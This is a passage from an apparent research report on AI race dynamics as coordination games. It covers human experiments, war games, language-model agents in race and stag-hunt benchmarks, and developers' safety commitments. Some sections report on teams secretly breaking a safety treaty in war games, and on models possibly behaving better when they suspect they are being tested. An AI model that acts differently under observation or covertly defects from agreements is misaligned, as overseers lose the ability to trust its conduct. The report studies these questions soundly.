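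| Only the player Unsafe | 0.8 | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | 2.3 | +23% |

The paper's title overstates its findings. After a round in which both players chose Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, as the title suggests. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. In a simpler regression that doesn't separate these cases, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

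People who chose Unsafe in the first round had 23% to 34% higher odds of choosing it later, depending on the regression, but only the highest estimate is statistically significant. This is weak evidence that an early choice sets a lasting standard. The pattern could also mean that some people were more inclined to choose Unsafe throughout.

The copying effect is weaker in the preregistered model, where a rival's Unsafe move raises the odds that a player copies it by only about a third, and the result just misses statistical significance. This model allows each pair to have its own general level of unsafe play, so it mostly measures how players react from one round to the next. But the experimenters matched people at random, so pairs probably came to differ partly because the two players influenced each other. The model may therefore remove some of the real effect.

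Neither regression can prove that one player's Unsafe move caused the other's. Both players were responding to the whole history of their race, and a rival who had just played Unsafe had often played it before. A cleaner test would pair people with a computer that chooses its moves at random.

### Hurrying or giving up

Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players spend money to reach a discovery first. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a theory by Christopher Harris and John Vickers and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and the race didn't turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

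In a newer experiment, by contrast, players who fell behind tended to reduce their effort. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people play 470 races. In each round, a player could invest 0, 1 or 2 points of effort, at increasing cost, and the first to accumulate 16 points of knowledge won. On average, players invested about 1.7 points when level, 1.5 when leading and 0.9 when behind. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

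The contrast with the AI race probably arises partly because failing to catch up has different consequences. A follower in a patent race who spends more and still loses has wasted the money. In the AI race, Unsafe moves earned more right away, and a player who still lost couldn't suffer a setback, so a follower lost nothing by trying to catch up. Similarly, a developer might give up if it could catch up only by buying far more chips, but hurry if it could catch up by skipping safety tests.

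### Why greater danger may not have helped

The 60% and 90% groups faced very different incentives, at least on paper. Suppose each player must play either Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. If *p* is the maximum risk, the player's expected earnings are

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

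Both players choosing Safe is stable if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be at least 0.515. Both choosing Unsafe is stable if 68 × (1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which requires *p* to be at most 0.921. Both outcomes are stable between these bounds, so the 60% and 90% groups were playing a coordination game. The 10% group was not, because a player there earned more from Unsafe whatever the rival did. Two unsafe players in that group even earned slightly more than two safe ones, 61 compared with 59.

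We can use these payoffs to calculate how confident a player must be that the rival will be safe, which the paper doesn't do. At a maximum risk of 60%, always playing Unsafe earns 48.6 against a safe rival and 27.2 against an unsafe one, so Safe is the better choice only if the player is at least 68% confident. At 90%, always playing Unsafe earns 12.2 and 6.8, and the player needs to be only 3% confident. The risk-dominant outcome is therefore Unsafe in the 60% group and Safe in the 90% group, yet people played Unsafe equally often in both.

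This doesn't show that risk dominance is a poor guide to behaviour, because the participants could change their moves during the race. As Fernández Domingos and Han point out, a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a rival who plays Unsafe once and Safe afterwards wins by half a step with a 10% risk of a setback. That rival can expect to earn 99 points instead of 59.

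Most people mixed the two moves, and the maximum risk matters much less against a rival who does that. If the rival plays Unsafe in five of nine rounds, we can use the game's rules to calculate what a player would earn on average.

| Player's own Unsafe moves | Result | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | Ties | 43 | 32 |
| 6 | Wins | 69 | 46 |
| 9 | Wins | 48 | 12 |

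The best plan in both groups is to play Unsafe once more than the rival. The extra danger reduces the player's earnings but doesn't change the best plan. If people were trying to stay just ahead of each other, we would expect the two groups to behave alike. Other explanations are possible, including that the game was too complicated to work out in a few minutes. Kassab and Xie describe an earlier patent-race experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues in which people also responded less to changes in the payoffs than theory predicted. A theory that allows for mistakes fitted those results better.

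In Fernández Domingos and Han's own model, players imitate successful strategies. At a 90% risk, the only stable strategy of the four considered is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind but does better by losing. In a nine-round race, the loser earns 16.6 points, while the winner faces the 90% risk and can expect only 11.8. If players readily copy whichever strategy earns the most, the model predicts that unsafe play will almost disappear at this level of risk. Its predictions come close to the real data only if players give payoffs little weight when deciding whom to copy.

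The null result is a reason for AI policymakers to be cautious about relying on penalties alone. Harsher penalties for a reckless winner may make a safe outcome possible with hardly any trust, but people may still not reach it.

### What the race game leaves out

In this game, a setback wiped out only that player's earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. If either player's setback wiped out both players' earnings, and players chose only between the two simplest strategies, they would need less confidence that the other would play Safe before doing so themselves. At a maximum risk of 60%, the required confidence falls from 68% to 46%, because two unsafe players would each face two chances of ruin. Shared danger could therefore make restraint easier, although a player who cared only about beating the rival might not mind if both lost their earnings.

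Players also couldn't make announcements or agreements. Messages often helped in the stag hunt experiments, and the 60% version of this game has a similar structure. But Aumann's objection applies here, since someone who plans to play Unsafe earns more if the rival plays Safe. Adding messages to this experiment would test directly whether announcements still work when there is a prize for getting ahead.

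Research on patent races provides some evidence on formal cooperation. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (Silipo, 2005) analysed when rivals would agree to work together, which in the model also meant moving more slowly, and tested the predictions in 86 races. Kassab and Xie report that players who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who didn't, and that they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. If AI developers behave the same way, an agreement to slow down would be easiest to reach while they are close together and far from what they regard as the finish line.

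The experiment also had no group that raced without a rival or for a smaller prize, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher pay for each Unsafe move. The participants, whose average age was 28, played for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, so the earlier cautions about comparing students with companies apply here too.

### War games with people who know the field

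War games involve players who are closer to the real decision-makers and let them talk, but offer less experimental control. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of extremely powerful AI. Players usually form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide up their research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. At least 39 of the sessions included AI experts, and four were for AI companies.

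When all research was public, the company teams almost always started racing. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When teams did agree, the facilitator privately asked each one whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose not to. In one example, a company signs a treaty not to advance the frontier until the safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

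No team ever delayed its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered this option in almost every game and many players worried about AI safety in real life. Pausing earlier, before anyone had such a system, often led to better outcomes. However, governments that took strong safety measures in the first turns sometimes moved on to other goals later.

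Some of this behaviour may come from the game's design. Teams had victory conditions, and after the last turn nobody could punish a team for cheating or reward it for restraint. A real company has to deal with its rivals, customers and regulators after a release, unless it believes winning the race will make them irrelevant. Asking players in private whether they want to break an agreement may also encourage them to break one.

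Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is subjective. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and then co-wrote the paper. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, and many of the players came from groups already interested in AI risk. The sessions therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real agreement would fail. They are more useful for identifying ways one could fail, such as secret research, that negotiators might otherwise overlook.

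The paper recommends combining binding agreements with strong technical verification. This is sensible advice, but the games aren't independent evidence for it, because their rules made defecting harder if the players had put more work into verification. The facilitator also told teams how easy defecting would be when asking whether they would do it.

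## Experiments with language model agents

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action. Companies now deploy these agents in teams that share computing power and a budget, so the agents themselves may have to coordinate on how careful to be. If one agent in a chain skips a check, for example, everything that later agents build on its work can be wrong. Researchers also use agents as cheap substitutes for human subjects. A deployed agent's foolish choice has consequences whatever the reason for it, but a substitute's foolish choice may not be evidence of how people behave.

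### Agents in the AI race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play a two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people. Unsafe moves in the race are faster and earn more, but the winner can lose everything by using them. Each model raced against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini Flash models. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

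The models also responded very differently to danger. The table gives the share of Unsafe moves at each level of maximum risk. (The figures for people leave out the first round.)

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
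| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the level of risk. It played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, and its average Unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played Safe at 60%. This is close to the best joint strategy, since both players gain from mutual Unsafe play only at 10%. Unsafe is still the risk-dominant choice at 60%, so Opus 5 seems to have favored the best joint outcome over risk dominance. That is easier against a copy of itself, which will probably reason the same way. However, the paper is inconsistent on the details, because it also puts all of Opus 5's races in groups that opened with both players choosing Safe.

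A short description of the company's boss could affect the models' choices more than the danger did. Pham and colleagues gave some models one of six descriptions, ranging from very cautious to very daring. Switching from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let agents make safety decisions could therefore make them more or less careful by rewording their instructions, perhaps unintentionally.

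### Races with three to five companies

Pham and colleagues also ran larger races with the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time in these larger races, compared with about 55% in pairs.

These figures can't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs also change with the number of companies. Suppose again that each company must play the same move throughout a race with a maximum risk of 60%. Mutual safety is stable with two companies. But three safe companies split the prize and earn 36 each, while one that switches can expect 46. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as it does with four or five companies. At a maximum risk of 90%, mutual safety is stable for every group size from two to five.

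The models' choices hardly changed with the level of risk. With three companies, GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 84% of the time when the risk was 60% and 82% of the time when it was 90%.

GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading or tied for the lead (20%). With a daring boss the pattern reversed, but that may only be because companies that often play Unsafe tend to take the lead.

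### Stag hunts in realistic stories

*GT-HarmBench*, first released in February 2026, includes 317 stag hunts, each written as a story about an AI risk. Fifteen models each played both sides without exchanging messages and reached the best joint outcome 57% of the time on average.

| Model | Best joint outcome in stag hunts | In prisoner's dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 27% |
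| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 98% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |

A self-interested player should do better in stag hunts than in prisoner's dilemmas, and Gemini 3 Flash fits this description. But five of the fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did worse in the stag hunts. Perhaps these models treat exploiting a cooperative rival as wrong, but treat choosing the secure action in a stag hunt as merely prudent. If so, training a model not to exploit others won't necessarily make it rely on them to cooperate.

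Models did better in simple coordination games, where the two sides only need to choose the same option. They matched 80% of the time, and 85% when the story also stated the payoffs. They matched partly by choosing the first option listed. When the researchers shuffled the options, the success rate fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points, though by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents can therefore use list order as a focal point, but only if they see the options in the same order.

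Average success across all the games was also 6 points lower when different models played each other than when a model played a copy of itself, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Agents from rival companies would be playing different models, so the results from copies overstate how well they would do.

### Promises, contracts and recommendations

*GT-HarmBench* also tested five ways of improving the outcome with six of the models, each by adding text to the stories. The added text described, for instance, an exchange of non-binding messages, a binding contract, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. All five helped on average. The mediator raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62%, while contracts raised it by only 3.

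These averages cover all the games, and the paper doesn't give the gains for stag hunts alone. The mediator most closely resembles the outside recommendations that worked so well with people. But since language models are trained to follow instructions, they may obey a mediator even against their own interest. That could be useful in an agent working for a company, but it would also leave the agent vulnerable to bad recommendations.

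Promises made crashes more common in chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. Each would like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash, when both go straight, is the worst outcome. Models crashed in 6% of cases without any added text, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. The rate rose because models that expected the other driver to swerve often went straight.

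Theory predicts this, because care is a strategic substitute in the game of chicken, meaning that each player has less reason to be careful when the other is more careful. If both players are reassured that the other will be careful, they may crash. An agent that responds sensibly to promises could therefore make things better or worse, depending on the game.

### Ten agents and the lowest effort

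In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested agents in the weakest-link game. Ten copies of a model each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. As in the 1990 experiment with students, effort cost half of what it could earn. If the others choose independently, high effort is worthwhile only if an agent is at least about 93% sure that each of them will also choose it.

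Most of these models chose high effort, unlike the students in groups of 14 to 16, who fell to the lowest level. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 35 models that anyone can download, and 64% of the results were within a fifth of the best possible effort. Some of the smallest models, including Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 1B, averaged 9.9 to 10. Larger ones such as OLMo 3.1 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 averaged between 6.1 and 9.5.

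The small models seem to have chosen large numbers whatever the game, so they probably weren't better at coordinating. In another game, they took nearly the maximum from a shared pool, although taking less was best for everyone. In a third, they each contributed about 9 tokens per round when each needed to contribute only 1 to avert a disaster.

The instructions also encouraged agents to choose high numbers by stating that the best outcome for everyone is for all players to choose 10, which is almost a public recommendation. A second set of instructions left that sentence out. The new wording made no difference on average across six games, but Kumar and colleagues don't report the weakest-link game separately. The second set also told agents that they had seven fellow players when they had nine.

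Average effort can hide a failure in this game, too. If all ten agents choose 9, each earns 9. If nine choose 10 and one chooses 0, the average effort is still 9, but the nine lose 10 each and the tenth earns nothing. Each game also lasted only three rounds, so small slips had little time to add up.

Group size made no clear difference across the six games. Groups in the weakest-link game had 6 to 20 agents, all larger than the pairs and trios in which people do best. Asking agents to consider what the others were thinking moved them slightly closer to the best joint outcome, but asking them to reason step by step had no effect.

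Kumar and colleagues wrote a prompt for group discussion but report no comparison of play with and without it, so the paper doesn't show what discussion would change. The prompt lets each agent talk only to its own group of five, even though the lowest effort among all ten agents sets everyone's payoff. Discussion would therefore not have created common knowledge among all the players.

### Does play predict teamwork?

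Kumar and colleagues then gave the same models a more realistic task. Four small teams of agents had to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report while sharing one budget. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the reports.

In the first version of the paper, models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game produced more accurate, higher-quality and more complete reports. A later version added six models, a control for mathematical ability and more than twice as many test conditions, and two of these three results reversed.

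| Change in the report's score (0 to 1) for a model one standard deviation higher in weakest-link effort | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.048 | +0.019 |
| Quality | +0.091 | −0.039 |
| Completeness | +0.150 | −0.096 |

The last figure isn't robust either. It shrinks to −0.022 and can't be distinguished from zero when the researchers estimate the models' behaviour in the games separately from their teamwork. Only the small link with accuracy remains in both analyses. A company shouldn't rely on the weakest-link game to choose agents for careful teamwork, especially because a model can score well by always choosing a large number.

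### Do early choices last?

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studied how agents settle on a convention. Agents met in random pairs, each picked a name from a list, and they earned points if the names matched. No agent could see what the whole group was doing, but the group still converged on one name. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all now old.

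Groups favoured some names over others even when individual agents showed no initial preference, so early accidents were not the only cause of the outcome. If the same name tends to win each time a group starts afresh, the result depends less on chance and more on how the model reacts to successes and failures. Al-Ubaydli made a similar point about groups of cautious people.

A large enough minority of committed agents that always used a different name could also get the rest to abandon the convention and adopt that name. The same method would work just as well for undermining a good standard as for replacing a poor one.

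The names in this experiment were equally good, and agents lost little when they failed to match, so it is weaker evidence of how groups leave a low safety standard. None of these experiments checks whether a group of agents stays at a low standard after it is announced, or reports how agents' effort changes when effort reduces their payoff more, though both would be cheap to test.

### Agents as substitutes for people

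The race experiment gives the best evidence on whether agents can replace human subjects, because people and models played the same game. Neither GPT-5.4-nano nor Claude Sonnet 5 matched people in both how often they played Unsafe and how much they copied their rival. Pham and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54% of the time, compared with 56% for people. But the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, predicted very little of what GPT-5.4-nano did. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but that model played Unsafe less than half as often as people did.

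People also varied more than the models did. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and people used all eleven. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. This isn't very surprising, since repeated runs of one model are more like one person playing many times than like a group of people. A researcher could mix several models to get more variety, but would need data from people to know the right mix.

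Giving agents personalities doesn't solve the problem. An agent told that its boss likes risk may play completely differently, but people's own attitudes to risk didn't predict how they played. A simulation with personalities would therefore produce a strong effect that doesn't appear in the human data.

Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model than the seven in the main comparison. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They report no such test for the seven. Trivial changes also affected Qwen's play. Changing the story around the game changed its choices in six comparisons when the letter P meant Safe and Q meant Unsafe, but had no effect when the letters swapped meanings.

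Larger models pose a different problem because their training data probably includes descriptions of these games. When *GT-HarmBench* reduced its prisoner's dilemmas to bare payoffs, models gave the textbook answer, defection, 91% of the time on average. With the stories and no stated payoffs, they cooperated in 47% of cases. A model that recognises a famous experiment may repeat what its training data contains about it, which would look like a successful prediction of human behaviour. Models might also behave better if they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found signs of this in only 0.34% of the written reasoning they checked, though a model may not write down everything that influences it.

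The results also go out of date quickly. *GT-HarmBench* reports play by Claude models only up to the 4.5 generation, while its current version uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 to classify their reasoning. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers could retest them. When agents are studied as players, each new model therefore has to be tested again, preferably against the other models it will meet. When they are studied as substitutes, another researcher may be unable to check a finding a year later.

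## The record of developers' published safety commitments

AI companies have been making public safety commitments since 2023. Many of these are in safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards the developer will require at each one. The frameworks work as public signals because rivals read them and know that other rivals do too. The first frameworks could have become a minimum standard for the industry, an upper limit on what developers promised, or neither.

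### How the first framework spread

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains how the policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and the safeguards that would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable at each. If it couldn't put the safeguards for the next level in place before its models reached that level, it would pause. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

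The Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, summarises two joint pledges that companies made in this period. Sixteen companies joined the White House commitments in three phases in 2023 and 2024 and promised to follow broad principles of safety, security and trust. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies made more specific promises to publish safety frameworks, test their models for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place.

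METR (2025) counted twelve published frameworks that March, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia and a draft from xAI. Nine of the twelve had appeared in the roughly ten months after Google DeepMind's. This could mean that the Seoul pledge did more to spread frameworks than Anthropic's example did, although the companies might have published them anyway as their models improved.

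Some of the copying is explicit. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced two documents, one on what a model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough. Six months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adopted both kinds of document and acknowledged in a footnote that they parallel Anthropic's. Another footnote credits Meta's framework with helping shape the five criteria OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also acknowledges the wider discussion of such frameworks.

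Developers' published safety policies look alike in outline, but their contents vary a good deal. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes the Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI policies as having similar "bones". Of the twelve frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set capability thresholds and eleven cover the security of model weights. But xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Nvidia and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields.

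In the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2025) recommended a security level for each dangerous capability and described these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It added that its own security might exceed them in places. Other developers could meet such a minimum without matching everything Google does.

Having a safety framework became fairly normal among large Western developers, and in that sense the early frameworks set a minimum standard, though not for every developer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares eight developers and lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

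### What happened to the promise to pause

Publishing a framework is easy, at least compared with delaying a model. The demanding part of Anthropic's first policy was its promise to pause, which didn't depend on what other developers did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

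The first major revision, in October 2024, kept this promise but loosened some of the rules around it. Anthropic went from running full assessments every three months to every six. It also replaced some exact numbers, such as a sixfold safety buffer between tests and the danger level, with general requirements. Anthropic said that the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well, and that nobody yet knew enough to set the right buffer. These reasons are plausible, so a looser rule may not mean that a developer is taking less care.

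Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further by ending the company's unconditional commitment to pause, which had lasted two years and five months. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

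Anthropic's explanation resembles the theory in this report and uses the phrase "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

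Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. In a stag hunt, a group can reach a worse outcome this way without anyone cheating, because rivals that become less confident in Anthropic have more reason to move fast themselves.

However, rivals learn little from a promise that a company wouldn't keep under pressure, and dropping such a promise may do less harm than it seems to. Version 3.0 also added requirements. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report if it covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, although it doesn't describe them as hard commitments.

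### Clauses that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

Under the framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done before lowering its safeguards in response. It can lower them only in the area of capability concerned, and only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

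GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models. According to GovAI, some companies may lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 says that adopting certain safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". This is nearly the weakest-link rule. The passage supplies a reason for Google DeepMind to lower its safeguards, though it doesn't announce that the company will do so.

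Anthropic's version 3.0 has clauses that commit the company to more care when its rivals take more care. The first two clauses apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Clause | What triggers it | What the company promises or permits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards | It must stay more protective than the rival |
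| Anthropic, 2026: clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The promise ends when the lead does |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | All competitors with such models can make that argument | Anthropic will match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary | Anthropic needs strong evidence about every one of them |
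| Anthropic, 2026: better safeguard | A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it | It won't necessarily delay a model |

The clause about a clear lead resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The clause about careful rivals is harder to trigger than it looks. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be only about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they were careful enough, which a secretive rival could withhold.

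These clauses leave out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has close rivals and some are careful while others aren't. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in such cases too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of July 2026 says it "would strongly consider" pausing. This describes an attitude, so it would be difficult to show that the company had broken it.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an older promise of this kind from the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was both close to AGI and safe enough to deserve help, and it has obvious reasons to doubt either.

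### What a conditional clause can do for care

A developer in a stag hunt risks being the only careful one, and a conditional clause reduces this risk. In the original example, a careful developer with a fast rival got 0. Suppose a clause lets it speed up soon after noticing that its rival is fast, so that it gets 4. It then needs to be only 33% confident that its rival will be careful, instead of 71%, for care to be the better choice. The clause can therefore lead a company to start being careful when it otherwise wouldn't.

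The required confidence depends heavily on how quickly the careful developer can react. If rigorous confirmation takes so long that it gets a payoff of only 2, the required confidence rises to 60%. OpenAI's insistence on confirming the facts protects it against false alarms but also leaves it exposed for longer.

A company in a stag hunt would want to keep a promise to be careful if everyone else is, which is another advantage of making the promise conditional. It would have less reason to keep an unconditional promise if a rival turned out to be moving fast. In this respect, Anthropic's new promises are more believable than its old one, unless the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

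Conditional promises also don't determine which of the two stable outcomes occurs. If every developer promises to be careful once the others have shown that they are, they could all be careful, or they could all keep waiting until one of them goes first.

### How a clause can spread a reduction

Suppose four developers each have safeguards rated 8 out of 10, and a fifth releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. If all four have OpenAI's clause, and each decides that weakening its own safeguards would add little to the overall risk, they could all drop to 4 in response.

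The requirement to stay more protective helps here because it stops any of the four from going below 3. Without it, they could keep undercutting one another with no lower limit. But the clause has no rule for raising safeguards again, so if the fifth company later improved to 7, the other four wouldn't have to return to 8.

The condition about overall risk may also be weaker than it sounds. Suppose the careless model creates a 10% chance of a severe disaster, and the four other developers would each add one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each might reasonably call its own addition small, but if all four relax, the risk rises to about 14%. To prevent this, the developers would have to judge their changes together, or measure each change against the risk on a fixed date instead of the risk their rivals' releases have already created.

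Elsewhere in the same framework, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. It judges whether a danger is new by comparing it with what people could do with the tools available in 2021. The competitor clause instead lets the baseline move each time somebody releases a riskier model.

How much sense OpenAI's clause makes depends on the kind of danger. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, stronger protection on an equally capable model achieves little, because the terrorist will use the unprotected one. Misuse is therefore close to the weakest-link case. But when the danger is a model that causes harm on its own initiative, one company's care reduces the total risk even if a rival is careless. The clause nonetheless covers all the dangers OpenAI tracks, including AI systems that improve themselves.

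In OpenAI's normal review process, its safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This consideration is separate from the competitor clause, and OpenAI is not required to announce how much difference it made. A careless rival could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without the public learning of it.

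### The critics' replies

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause allowing it to lower its safeguards as soon as the framework came out. The critics have a fair point, since rivals could infer from such an announcement that their own carelessness might look less bad. OpenAI can answer that it has to admit any reduction publicly, while a company with no such clause could lower its safeguards quietly.

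Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sees some value in these clauses because they are transparent and tell others how a developer will react, which rivals need to know. But he points out that they relax commitments without improving the response to a danger. A developer could just as well promise to respond to a careless release by warning governments or helping to limit the damage.

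Others object that the frameworks promised too little in the first place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what to do about its highest level of danger. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, examined the frameworks of five companies and found no adequate plan for catastrophic risk in any of them. It also argued that the frameworks fall short of what older industries expect of a risk assessment, even though the worst accident in those industries would be far less severe than human extinction.

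If MIRI is right, the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment matters less, because even companies that followed their frameworks perfectly would be unsafe. But even a weak framework gives employees and outsiders a text to hold the company to, and companies have often strengthened details in later versions.

### Do companies keep their promises?

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. About ten months later, in March 2025, only twelve frameworks existed, so at most 60% of the signatories had published one. The twelve included frameworks from all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This count doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks.

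According to the Longterm Wiki, research suggests that developers' compliance with the White House commitments varies widely and that enforcement is lacking. The site is a secondary source, so this is weak evidence. It does fit the theory, because developers can easily promise to follow broad principles, and outsiders can't easily see when they break that promise.

METR's comparison of developers' safety policies records which elements appear in each one. The Future of Life Institute compares the policies with the European Union's code of practice for AI, whose measures for developers include defining measurable limits on the risk they will accept. Both methods are good at finding gaps in a policy, but the text alone can't show that a company tested a model properly or delayed one it wanted to release.

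Outsiders often have to take a company's word that it has kept its safety commitments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, calls the update an improvement overall but says the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its own main procedures. The review provides some outside scrutiny, but it doesn't assess whether the procedures made the models safe.

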